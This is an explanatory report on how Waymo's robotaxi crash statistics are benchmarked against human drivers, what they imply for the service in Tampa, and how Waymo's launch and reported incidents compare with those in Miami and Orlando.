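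When Waymo had driven about 170 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rise to 95% since then is weak evidence that the cars improved, because one more serious crash would have lowered the newest figure to 93%. The count stayed at three between March and June 2026, while human drivers would have had roughly eight to eleven serious crashes over the extra distance. But Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publishing, so a serious crash could still be added for the latest months.

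Waymo's figure for crashes causing injuries of any severity is less dramatic but much more solid, because one crash more or less would not noticeably change it. Its cars had about 183 such crashes up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of about 1,024.

### How each choice in the benchmark moves the result

A benchmark starts with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes, divided by the miles that people drove. It has to count vehicles rather than crashes because a robotaxi company's record does. Waymo points out that American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashed vehicles per million miles, 61% below the national vehicle rate. Comparing it with the national crash rate, which makes it look only 33% lower, is a mistake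 because Waymo's rate counts vehicles.

Both studies leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven few driverless miles or none. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with all drivers in the surrounding urban area, so their San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland. Waymo bases its benchmark on the counties it serves and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This weighting raises the benchmark crash rate because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

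Human drivers in San Francisco had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study but 6.71 in Waymo's newest data. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and the choice of streets probably explains most of the rest. Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there according to the IIHS data, and 90% fewer according to its own.

Waymo's choice seems fairer, since a car that drives in central San Francisco shouldn't be judged against suburban roads. But it makes the overall figure depend heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for about 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the serious crashes that the benchmark predicts. If San Francisco's benchmark were as low as the one for Los Angeles, the overall figure would fall from 95% to about 92%.

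Neither study adjusts for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour for these streets. Crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo does more of its driving at night, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

Robotaxi companies have had to report collisions to NHTSA that are so slight most drivers would never call the police. In 41% of the collisions in Waymo's newest data, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, the IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They counted the crashes they rated "yes" or "maybe" and left out those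 they rated "no".

| Waymo's driverless crashes, 2021–2024 | Number | Rate compared with human drivers' police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Every crash on a public road | 372 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 88% lower |

The same cars driving the same miles can therefore look much worse than human drivers or much better. The top row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that police recorded. The IIHS researchers chose the more cautious of the other two comparisons.

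About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries, so the 94% and 95% figures for those don't depend on it.

Both headline figures count crashes regardless of who caused them. This avoids arguments about blame and includes crashes in which a car drives legally but so oddly that other people hit it. The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Counting only those would cut Waymo's rate by 84%, but the human rate would also have to exclude drivers who weren't to blame. If one driver was responsible for each human crash, Waymo's rate would be roughly 90% lower than the human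 rate, instead of 68% lower.

Insurance claims also help show who was at fault, because liability insurers pay mainly for harm their own customers cause. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. The study covered 25.3 million miles, but it isn't independent, because Waymo conducted it with the insurer Swiss Re.

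About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated are also down by 82%. This is a good answer because airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too.

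### How many miles are enough

If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, its chance of driving M miles without killing anyone is e^(−rM). That chance is about 5% when r is 3/M and lower when r is higher, so statisticians call 3/M the 95% upper bound on the death rate of a fleet with no deaths in M miles.

Human driving has resulted in about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If the human rate is 1.2, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million) to show that its own rate was lower.

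Waymo has now driven farther than that, but the distance alone proves nothing about deaths. The company doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, and it says it doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze them on their own. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles, and a second to about 525 million, even if another driver caused both. A fleet much safer than human drivers could also fail the test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death.

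The number of miles needed also depends on whether researchers count deaths or vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the death rate partly because two vehicles can be involved in one death. By that measure, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that a driverless fleet has a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

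A single city's record is far shorter. Waymo hasn't published its Tampa mileage, so the example below uses a hypothetical five million miles a year. The serious-injury rate is Waymo's benchmark for Atlanta, and the rate for all injuries is an invented round number within the range of Waymo's five areas.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers in 5 million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
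|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 0.06 | 250 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.22 | 1.1 | About 14 million |
| Any injury | 3 | 15 | 1 million |

If Waymo's cars drove five million miles without a particular outcome, such as a death or serious injury, the upper bound on the rate of that outcome would be 0.6 per million miles. For deaths, that is 50 times the human rate, so a year without one in Tampa would provide almost no evidence of safety. A year without a serious injury would still leave open the possibility that Waymo's serious-injury rate was more than twice that of human drivers.

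Injury crashes are the useful measure because there would be enough of them to compare Waymo with human drivers. Human drivers would have about 15 over that distance. If Waymo had three, the upper bound would be about 7.8, which would show that its rate was at least 48% lower. Eight crashes would be just few enough to show a lower rate, but nine would be too many, even though nine is 40% fewer than 15.

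Atlanta is a real example of about this size. Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes there over 5.4 million miles, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Its cars also had no serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Its table lists this as a 100% reduction, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 30% of the time. Waymo (2025) had been more careful the previous September, when it made no comparison for Atlanta because its cars had driven too few miles there.

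### Waymo's part in its own evaluation

Waymo calculated the 94% figure for its own cars, but says anyone can check it. The method comes from three papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) built the benchmarks for human drivers, and Kusano and colleagues applied them to 7.1 million driverless miles in a 2024 paper and 56.7 million in a 2025 paper. Waymo also publishes its mileage and the federal report number of every crash it counts, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

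The IIHS study is strong evidence against the charge that Waymo chose a flattering method. It does less to address the concern that the data come from Waymo, because the researchers, though independent of the company, still used its mileage figures and crash descriptions. Companies had removed some information from nearly all of the descriptions, and some were blank.

Small errors in the mileage or in the choice of which crashes to exclude wouldn't change the result much. To erase the 68% difference, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage threefold, or the researchers would need to have wrongly excluded nearly half of the 308 driverless crashes they considered too minor to report. A more realistic concern is that police had some involvement in about 16% of the crashes the researchers excluded across all companies. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes belonged in the count,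 its advantage would shrink to about 44%. That figure is probably too low, since an officer may stop at a scene without filing a crash report.

Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing types of crash instead of rates. In federal reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024, turning across another vehicle's path and hitting something other than a vehicle each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while the two numbers are equal for human drivers. The IIHS study found a similar ratio of two to 13.

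In the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. That difference could be due to chance. Abrupt braking may make a car more likely to be hit from behind, but the study gives no sign that Waymos attract such crashes.

Jang also found a reason to be cautious about judgements of fault. An AI model was given the companies' descriptions of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. It identified the driverless car as the one that hit the other in only seven. People may do better, but the companies write the descriptions, and a reader can easily adopt the company's view of who hit whom. The IIHS finding that Waymo was seldom the main contributor therefore deserves less confidence than the total of 64.

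Tesla, which runs Tampa's other robotaxi service, has no comparable public record. Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Without Tesla's mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for its cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring and compulsory mileage reports.

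### Does the record carry over to Tampa?

Neither figure includes any miles driven in Florida, and Teoh and colleagues warned that their results may not apply to places where Waymo opens later. In their study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin result is weak evidence of a higher crash rate because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

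San Francisco's 35% is harder to dismiss, but the benchmark may partly explain it. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with fewer than a third in Phoenix. This suggests that minor crashes in San Francisco often go unrecorded, which would make human drivers look better than they are. Arizona requires a police report when damage reaches $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. That lower threshold may make Waymo look better in Phoenix.

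Waymo's best reply is that its crash rates have stayed below the human benchmark as the company has grown. Up to June 2026, its injury-crash rate was lower than the benchmark in all five areas, ranging from 65% lower in Los Angeles to 90% lower in San Francisco. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June announcement that this consistency supports the conclusions. The consistency also makes a similar advantage in Tampa likely, although its size could easily differ.

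Rain is the most obvious gap in the data for Tampa. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on a wet road. The share was similar for human drivers, but two crashes are too few to show how the cars compare with people in a Florida downpour. Atlanta's record is more relevant but still short. Analysts have also noted that all of Waymo's miles come from urban roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This limitation matters less in Tampa, where Waymo keeps to mapped city streets.

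Tampa may have Waymo's newest vehicle platform, but the 94% figure combines many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo says it combines them because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. It relies on its internal safety review to approve each new version. This approach is sensible, but it means the public statistics can't confirm that the newest car is as safe as the old one until it has driven many millions of miles.

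An insurer would blend the two records using credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies to robotaxis. The estimate for a new city is based mostly on experience elsewhere at first, and the city's own crash record counts for more as the miles build up. Tampa's officials could likewise treat the 94% as a good starting estimate that local data should gradually replace.

### What a crash count leaves out

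Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The crash statistics don't include a car that blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus unless it also crashes. Waymo replies that if one of its cars stops in the road and someone runs into it, the crash counts. The statistics would still omit any harm to a patient waiting for a blocked ambulance.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as one where a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a tree. This is reasonable because police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles. The omission still matters if Waymos cause such crashes more often than people do, and no published count shows whether they do.

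Extra traffic could reduce the benefit too. Waymo argues that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. Its own figure of 82% fewer injury crashes per mile supports a stronger claim, that they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced. Even on the IIHS figure, they would have to drive about three. Empty trips between passengers are unlikely to add that much driving.

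### The Santa Monica collision

Both figures compare Waymo with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In its testing, Waymo uses a tougher standard, a careful driver it calls NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

Waymo can model how an attentive human driver would react in a single case, as it did after one of its cars struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The car hit the child at under 6 mph, and Waymo estimated that an attentive human would have done so at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, the car hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

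Koopman objected that a careful driver would already have slowed down. He told Muller that safe driving takes more than fast reflexes, since young drivers react faster than old ones but have much worse safety records.

A rough calculation supports him. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph, as the car did, takes nearly as much road as stopping from 16 mph. If the Waymo had approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child. That would have taken slightly more caution, not superhuman judgment. But many attentive human drivers would also have passed that school at 17 mph, and the child would probably have fared worse with one of them, according to Waymo's model.

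Crash rates can test part of Koopman's argument, because they reflect how a car approaches a hazard as well as how quickly it brakes. If Waymos habitually drove too fast around pedestrians, they should injure more of them than human drivers do. Up to June 2026, Waymos had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the human benchmark. That is good evidence about city driving in general, but streets outside schools at drop-off time make up a tiny part of it, so a weakness there could go unnoticed in the average. Checking would require crash rates for those streets at those hours, and the public data on human mileage are only annual averages.

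## Tampa since rides opened to the public

Waymo opened rides to the public in Tampa on 1 September 2026. Its service area covered nearly 50 square miles, in the middle of the range Tufts had given in May. FOX 13 Tampa Bay reported that it included Hyde Park, Westshore, Water Street and Ybor City. Riders could also go to Raymond James Stadium, Steinbrenner Field and the downtown arena. Driving near these venues is harder than driving on an ordinary street because thousands of people leave at once and police may direct traffic by hand.

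The station's list of destinations didn't include Tampa International Airport, although Westshore is right beside it. The county's aviation authority controls pick-ups at the airport, and neither it nor Waymo appears to have announced service to the terminal since.

On opening day, only people with an invitation could schedule rides on Waymo's app, although Lisciandrello (2026), in *The Waymo driverless taxi service is now in Tampa*, reported for the public radio station WUSF that people could now do so. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, more accurately described a gradual opening. A slow start has a safety benefit as well as a commercial one, since a fault that appears in the first weeks can affect fewer passengers. Waymo dropped the invitations on 14 October, but it doesn't appear to have published the number of cars or trips in Tampa before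 or after that date.

Jones (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*, reported on 3 December that Waymo had since introduced a feature for teenagers. Parents may well prefer a Waymo to a car driven by a stranger or a newly licensed friend. But a teenager riding alone has no adult on board to help decide whether to stay in the car if it does something alarming.

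Waymo was also testing in Pinellas County by early September and hoped to expand into St. Petersburg, though it appears to have given no opening date. Driverless rides can't currently take the interstate across the bay because Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets in November (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). The Gandy Bridge, which isn't an interstate, could be an alternative.

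### What the first riders and their supporters said

Two early passengers praised their rides to FOX 13 Tampa Bay. Paula Sofia Gomez, president of the Hispanic Professional Women's Association of Tampa Bay, called hers "really smooth". She said talking to a friend had distracted her and eased her nerves a little. Scott Young, who chairs the board of Lighthouse for the Blind & Low Vision, called his "very safe" and was amazed at what the car could detect and avoid.

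Both lead community organisations and rode within days of the opening, when tens of thousands of people were still waiting. Waymo says it works closely with community groups, so it may have invited their leaders early. If it did, their accounts could still be honest, but they would be a poor sample of Tampa's passengers.

Sofia Gomez said she relaxed in the driverless car once she stopped paying attention. Not paying attention is harmless in itself, because a passenger can't take over anyway, but it means her comfort isn't evidence of how well the car drove. Young may have been watching the screen on which Waymo shows passengers the objects around the car. The screen can show only objects the system has detected, not those it has missed.

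Waymo published two other local endorsements in its launch announcement. Laura Streed of AARP Florida, the state branch of a large organisation for older Americans, said that Waymo would be a great option for older adults, especially those who "don't want to drive anymore". Robotaxis could also improve safety, because someone with failing eyesight may keep driving if the alternative is staying at home, and having a robotaxi available could make it easier to stop. However, a robotaxi has no driver to help with a walking frame or shopping bags, so some of the people who most need to give up driving may be unable to use it.

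In the same announcement, Mayor Castor called the service "another effective – and exciting – way to get around". In November 2025 Castor had predicted fewer crashes and less congestion, and in August, safer transport. The September statement contained none of these predictions. It is a more modest endorsement and easier to defend, because the launch did give some residents another way to travel.

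The most specific account of a benefit to disabled riders came from Julia Cardenas in San Diego, who is blind and leads a local chapter of the National Federation of the Blind. She said in Waymo's announcement that she never knows whether a rideshare driver will turn away her dog. A driverless car removes that problem. Tampa's blind residents could gain as much, but they also have to find the right car at the kerb without a driver to call out to them. Waymo could show how well the service works for disabled riders in Tampa by publishing their waiting times and failed pick-ups.

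### The wrong-way ride after a Buccaneers game

In the first six weeks of public service, a Waymo carrying University of Tampa students drove into oncoming traffic after a Buccaneers football game, Brisk reported for WUSF on 13 October. The ride left the passengers "confused and frustrated", which suggests that nobody was seriously hurt. A picture with the story shows a man inside looking at his phone as the car heads into the oncoming traffic.

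The date and street are harder to establish, as are how long the car stayed on the wrong side, what the passengers and Waymo's remote staff did, how the ride ended, and how Waymo explained it. The students were riding before the service opened to everyone, so presumably at least one had an invitation.

Police sometimes reverse lanes near a stadium to empty the car parks faster after a football game. If they did so here, a Waymo that followed its map instead of the cones would have met traffic head-on. The software might also have interpreted an officer's wave as permission to use a lane that was still open to oncoming cars. Either error would resemble the trouble that police in Austin described, when Waymos followed the traffic signals instead of the officers.

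The error would be more worrying if the street had its usual layout, because a car could then turn onto the wrong side of a divided road on any ordinary day, and at similar junctions in other cities that use the same software. Waymo's recordings should show which explanation is right, because they include the camera footage and where the software placed the lanes.

The software probably didn't recognise the danger before the car entered the lane, or the car would have stopped or requested remote guidance. A remote worker could also have suggested the wrong route; in Austin, one wrongly cleared a Waymo to pass a school bus. Either way, the passengers couldn't steer. They could contact rider support, but explaining the problem takes time, and they may have only seconds before oncoming traffic reaches them.

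A safety driver would probably have seen the approaching cars and taken the wheel, so this ride bears more directly on Waymo's July decision to remove those drivers than anything else reported in Tampa since the opening. The software may never have driven through a Buccaneers crowd in Tampa with a safety driver on board. The team's regular season ended in early January, soon after Waymo started mapping the city, and the company announced the switch to driverless operation in July. Concerts and other events would have offered some practice, if Waymo used them.

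None of this shows that Waymos drive the wrong way more often than people do. Human drivers also make this mistake, and some drive drunk after football games. Waymo opened the service to everyone the day after Brisk's report, but it must have planned the opening earlier, so the timing is weak evidence of how seriously the company took the incident.

### What would appear in the federal crash data

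The ride won't appear in the federal crash data if the students' car wasn't in a collision. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a robotaxi company to report certain crashes if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Reportable crashes include any that cause a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, a vehicle that needs towing, or property damage above a certain threshold, and any collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly.

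Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a crash in Atlanta in October. A pickup truck was towing a trailer the wrong way along a one-way street. The Waymo stopped to let it pass, and the trailer hit the stationary car as the truck turned. The Waymo's passenger went to hospital with what the company called "alleged minor injuries". Waymo had to report that crash, in which the other driver was going the wrong way. On the Tampa ride, Waymo's own car was the one going the wrong way, but the company would have had to report it only if the ride ended in a reportable crash.

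No Waymo crash in Tampa appears to have reached the local news by early December 2026. NHTSA's data release up to 15 May 2026 can't show whether there were crashes that didn't make the news, because it ends before Waymo's driverless service in the city began. The agency publishes new data monthly, and the Atlanta report shows that Waymo was still filing in the autumn, so later releases could include them.

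Even then, a resident who saw a crash might struggle to identify it. NHTSA publishes the month but not the day, and companies can ask it to withhold their description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. The last two would be especially useful in Tampa, where people might want to know whether a crash happened in rain that the system wasn't supposed to handle.

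The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so a count of Tampa crashes wouldn't provide a crash rate for either Waymo or Tesla.

Anyone who witnesses a safety problem with an automated vehicle can report it to NHTSA, even if there was no crash. The agency says it reviews every complaint, and the students could have filed one. Complaints can't show how common a problem is, because most people don't file them, but several similar ones from the same city could prompt investigators to ask Waymo for its records.

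### How these events bear on the July concerns

Neither Tampa's police nor its city council appears to have responded publicly to the wrong-way ride. The city checks reported crashes daily, but that check would miss a car that drove into oncoming traffic and back out without crashing. Waymo says it regularly updates local officials, so it may have explained the incident to them privately, as it did in Austin after the shooting. The council could invite Waymo to explain the ride at a public meeting.

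| Concern by July 2026 | Known cases in Tampa, September to early December | Why the record is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Cars obstruct emergency crews | None | The city has no public log of blockages |
| Cars make bad decisions in unusual traffic | The wrong-way ride | It became public because passengers spoke to a reporter |
| Cars pass stopped school buses | None | A witness or camera has to record the offence |
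| Cars drive into floodwater | None | Waymo may keep its cars off the road in the worst weather |
| Cars crash and injure people | None | NHTSA's release up to May predates the driverless service |

The wrong-way ride partly supports the concern that DeVine reported in July as a "safety debate". It shows that a driverless Waymo could make a dangerous mistake in Tampa with passengers on board, which nobody could have proved before September. The ride is less relevant to NHTSA's July warning about emergency scenes, which NewsRadio WFLA reported locally. The two would be closely related only if the car had misread an officer or a temporary closure.

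One incident can prove that a failure is possible, but it is a very poor guide to how often that failure happens. If Waymo had given 50,000 rides in Tampa by early December (an invented figure) and this was the only wrong-way ride, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in about 9,000 rides to one in two million. The higher rate would mean several incidents a year in a busy city, while the lower might mean none for years. If other passengers had similar rides and told nobody, that range would understate the true rate.

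The absence of known injury crashes is just as hard to interpret. If the cars had driven half a million miles, human drivers who average three injury crashes per million miles would have had a 22% chance of having none over that distance, and a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes would have had about a 75% chance. So even if there really were no injury crashes in the first three months, that is only mildly encouraging.

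## How Tampa compares with Miami and Orlando

Tampa was the third city in Florida where the public could hail a Waymo. By 1 September 2026, the company had carried passengers in Miami for just over seven months and in Orlando for just over six, under the same state law and through the same stormy summer. People in Tampa could therefore look to two cities within a few hours' drive to see how the cars might behave.

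### How the Miami service grew

Waymo announced its plans for Miami on 5 December 2024. *Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, is coming to Miami* (Liedtke, 2024) reported that testing would begin in 2025 and paid rides in 2026, with the contractor Moove helping to manage the fleet. Waymo kept to that timetable. Driverless operation began in Miami in the week of 18 November 2025, according to Central Florida Lifestyle's *Waymo to Launch Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Orlando*, and the first members of the public rode on 22 January 2026.

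Those riders needed an invitation, and Waymo said that day that nearly 10,000 residents had signed up for one. The service area covered 60 square miles, including Wynwood, Brickell and Coral Gables. WLRN's *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami* (2026) reported that the cars stayed off the highways at first. By late February the area had grown to 100 square miles and extended across the bay to Miami Beach.

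Waymo stopped requiring invitations in both Miami and Orlando on 15 April, according to its *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026). It also began highway trips in Miami for riders who asked for them in the app. WSVN's *Waymo opens driverless rides to everyone in Miami, adds highway access* (2026) listed Interstate 95 and the Dolphin and Palmetto expressways. The service area grew again from 13 May (Electrek, 2026), shortly before Miami hosted football World Cup matches.

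Waymo began highway rides in Miami at a bad time, between 11 and 19 April, the two dates on which its cars entered closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The Miami rides ended on 11 November, when Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere after California's ban. Until then, five of Waymo's 13 areas, including Miami, had freeway service, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Orlando and Tampa did not.

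In January, Waymo promised service to Miami International Airport "soon", but Refresh Miami's *Waymo is headed to the highway and Miami is welcome to ride* reported in April that the cars still didn't go there.

### Supporters, critics and a very slow ride

Waymo's Miami launch announcement, like its Tampa one, quoted local supporters. Anthony Rodriguez, who chairs the county commission, wanted to make sure that the service met "our high standards for safety, transparency, and accountability", though Florida law gives counties no power to enforce such standards on robotaxi companies. Rachel Lamar of Mothers Against Drunk Driving said the cars held an "exciting promise" of preventing deaths if companies deployed them responsibly. Virginia Jacko, the head of Miami Lighthouse for the Blind, who is blind and travels with a guide dog, welcomed transport free of bias.

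On launch day, the Miami Herald's *Want to ride in a driverless vehicle?* reported that outside experts considered Waymo's safety claims impossible to verify independently. Critics also accused the company of releasing information selectively and said its cars would need to drive billions of miles before anyone could draw reliable scientific conclusions about their safety.

The first objection is weaker now than it was in January because the IIHS has since made its own comparison. Demanding billions of miles of driving makes some sense for deaths but is excessive for injury crashes, as the figures from Atlanta show.

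Two Miami Herald reporters tried Waymo's Miami service on 25 February. They waited 26 minutes for a car, and the ride from near the airport to a shopping centre in Brickell took 56 minutes and cost $30.88. An Uber arrived in two or three minutes, drove the route in 20 and cost about $10 less. According to the newspaper's article *Waymo's driverless cars are now picking up riders in Miami*, the Waymo froze for about three minutes while trying to merge into a turn lane, then let the reporters out in traffic instead of in a designated zone.

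The price and the wait affect only convenience, but the freeze and the drop-off also affect safety. A car that stops halfway into a turn lane risks being hit from behind, and a passenger who gets out in traffic has to watch for passing cars. The slow route probably involved a trade-off too, because avoiding highways kept the car out of fast traffic but took it past many more junctions and pedestrians.

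### Stalls, a police stop and smaller crashes

In January, before the public launch, a video circulated of a Waymo that appeared to stall on the Venetian Causeway, which links Miami with Miami Beach. The incident resembles the freeze in the turn lane and Sacone's description of Waymos getting "hung up" in Austin. None involved a reported injury. A stopped car is a bigger nuisance on a causeway than on a city street because the drivers behind it can't turn off at the next corner.

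A Miami police officer pulled over a driverless Waymo on 25 April, with a passenger filming from the back. The details need some caution because Hoodline's *Miami Cop Pulls Over Empty Waymo Taxi While Rider Keeps Camera Rolling* (2026) is AI-assisted, and its headline calls the taxi empty despite the passenger. The officer reportedly told the passenger he had followed the car for five to seven blocks because of the way it kept stopping. A member of Waymo's remote staff asked over the speakers whether everything was all right.

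If that account is correct, the car responded well to the police, pulling over and putting a human on the line much as Waymo's guide for first responders describes. But it had driven oddly enough over several blocks to attract an officer's attention.

The reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA are a better source on collisions. They cover at least six crashes in Miami between April and June 2026, none with reported injuries. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the filing for one, in which a Waymo had just moved off at a green light at 2:26 a.m. when an SUV entered the junction from the side. The Waymo was going 6 mph. In May, an SUV turned left from a stop sign into the path of a Waymo travelling at up to 38 mph, which slowed and steered right but didn't avoid the collision (Platform Aeronaut). In June, a Waymo had to be towed after a crash with a pickup truck,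 which the police investigated (Platform Aeronaut).

The other three Waymos weren't moving. One was waiting at a red light in June when it was in a crash with a speeding car, according to the copy on Platform Aeronaut. Another was in a hotel loading zone with its hazard lights on when a passenger opened the rear door just as a car came past. Platform Aeronaut classifies the incident as property damage only. A taxi driver might have told the passenger to wait, though many taxi passengers also open doors into traffic.

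The third stationary car deserves the most attention. Shortly after midnight in April, a car coming from behind clipped its rear corner while it was what Waymo described in its report on Platform Aeronaut as "parked in-lane". The other driver should have seen it, but the parked car's own software created a hazard by stopping in a traffic lane at that hour, so the other driver was only partly to blame.

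The Miami filings look much like Waymo's record elsewhere, in which other drivers cause most of the collisions. But all six descriptions come from the company, and Jang's test with the AI model showed how easily a reader of such reports can misjudge who hit whom.

### The cyclist in Miami Beach

The worst injury in these reports happened in Miami Beach one evening in July. Waymo told NHTSA that its car had slowed for a pedestrian and then stopped because another car was pulling out. The other car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist. The impact threw the bicycle into the front of the stopped Waymo, and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the report on The Machine Record.

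In the middle of the same month, police in Miami corrected a rumour that a Waymo had hit a cyclist. They said a human driver was responsible, according to Axios' *No, a Waymo did not hit a bicyclist in Miami* (2026). This may well be the same crash, in which case the police and the company agree about who hit the cyclist.

If Waymo added Miami to its safety data, this crash would probably count as serious, even though the Waymo car had stopped and someone else hit the cyclist. Waymo's newest figure is based on only three serious crashes, so adding this one would visibly change it.

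### The collision in Little Havana

A Waymo and a Miami police cruiser collided at about 10:30 am on Sunday 22 November 2026, at Northwest 17th Avenue and Seventh Street in Little Havana. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide* confirms the collision and reports that police said one person went to hospital. That person had been in the Waymo, and police didn't release their condition.

Waymo said its car had stopped at a traffic light when another vehicle struck the police car and pushed it into the Waymo. Police said only that they were still investigating the cause. Focal News' *Miami Police Cruiser and Waymo Collide at Little Havana Intersection, One Hospitalized* (2026) described deployed airbags in the Waymo, heavy damage to the cruiser around one of its driver's-side wheels, and a third damaged car at the scene.

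The third car's involvement fits Waymo's account, since a simple collision between the cruiser and the Waymo wouldn't explain it. But the police hadn't endorsed that account in coverage over the following days, and The Machine Record's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Miami police cruiser collided in Little Havana* lists an NBC Miami headline that attributes it to the company. The Waymo's camera footage and the traffic-light timings should settle fairly easily whether Waymo's account is right.

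If Waymo's account is right, the crash reveals very little about automated driving, because a human driver waiting at the same light would have been hit just as hard. That account also gives little support to Focal News's view that the crash raised questions about how driverless cars and emergency vehicles share the streets. Nobody has reported that the cruiser was on its way to an emergency, or that the Waymo got in its way. Apart from involving an emergency vehicle, the crash has little in common with the blocked ambulance in Austin.

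The crash should still appear in the federal data because an airbag inflated and someone went to hospital. Anyone in Tampa who later searches that data for Florida injury crashes will see that it involved a Waymo, a police car and a hospital trip, but will have to read the description to learn that the Waymo may have been stationary.

### Orlando

Waymo was visibly preparing in Orlando before it announced a service there. On 26 June 2025, a WKMG television crew filmed one of its cars gathering data at a junction north-west of downtown. Mayor Buddy Dyer met the company around then and said it studies how people drive in each city. *This Isn't Tomorrowland*, an article on the travel blog Your Mileage May Vary, quoted him as saying that "Orlando is not Miami" and that the company expected better driving in Orlando. He added that it still wanted to know whether people there stopped for pedestrians.

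In at least four of the Miami crashes, someone else ran into the Waymo, pulled out in front of it or started the chain of events. The same software should have fewer such crashes in a city with calmer drivers. A low count in Orlando would then partly reflect how people there drive, and a fair human benchmark there would be lower too.

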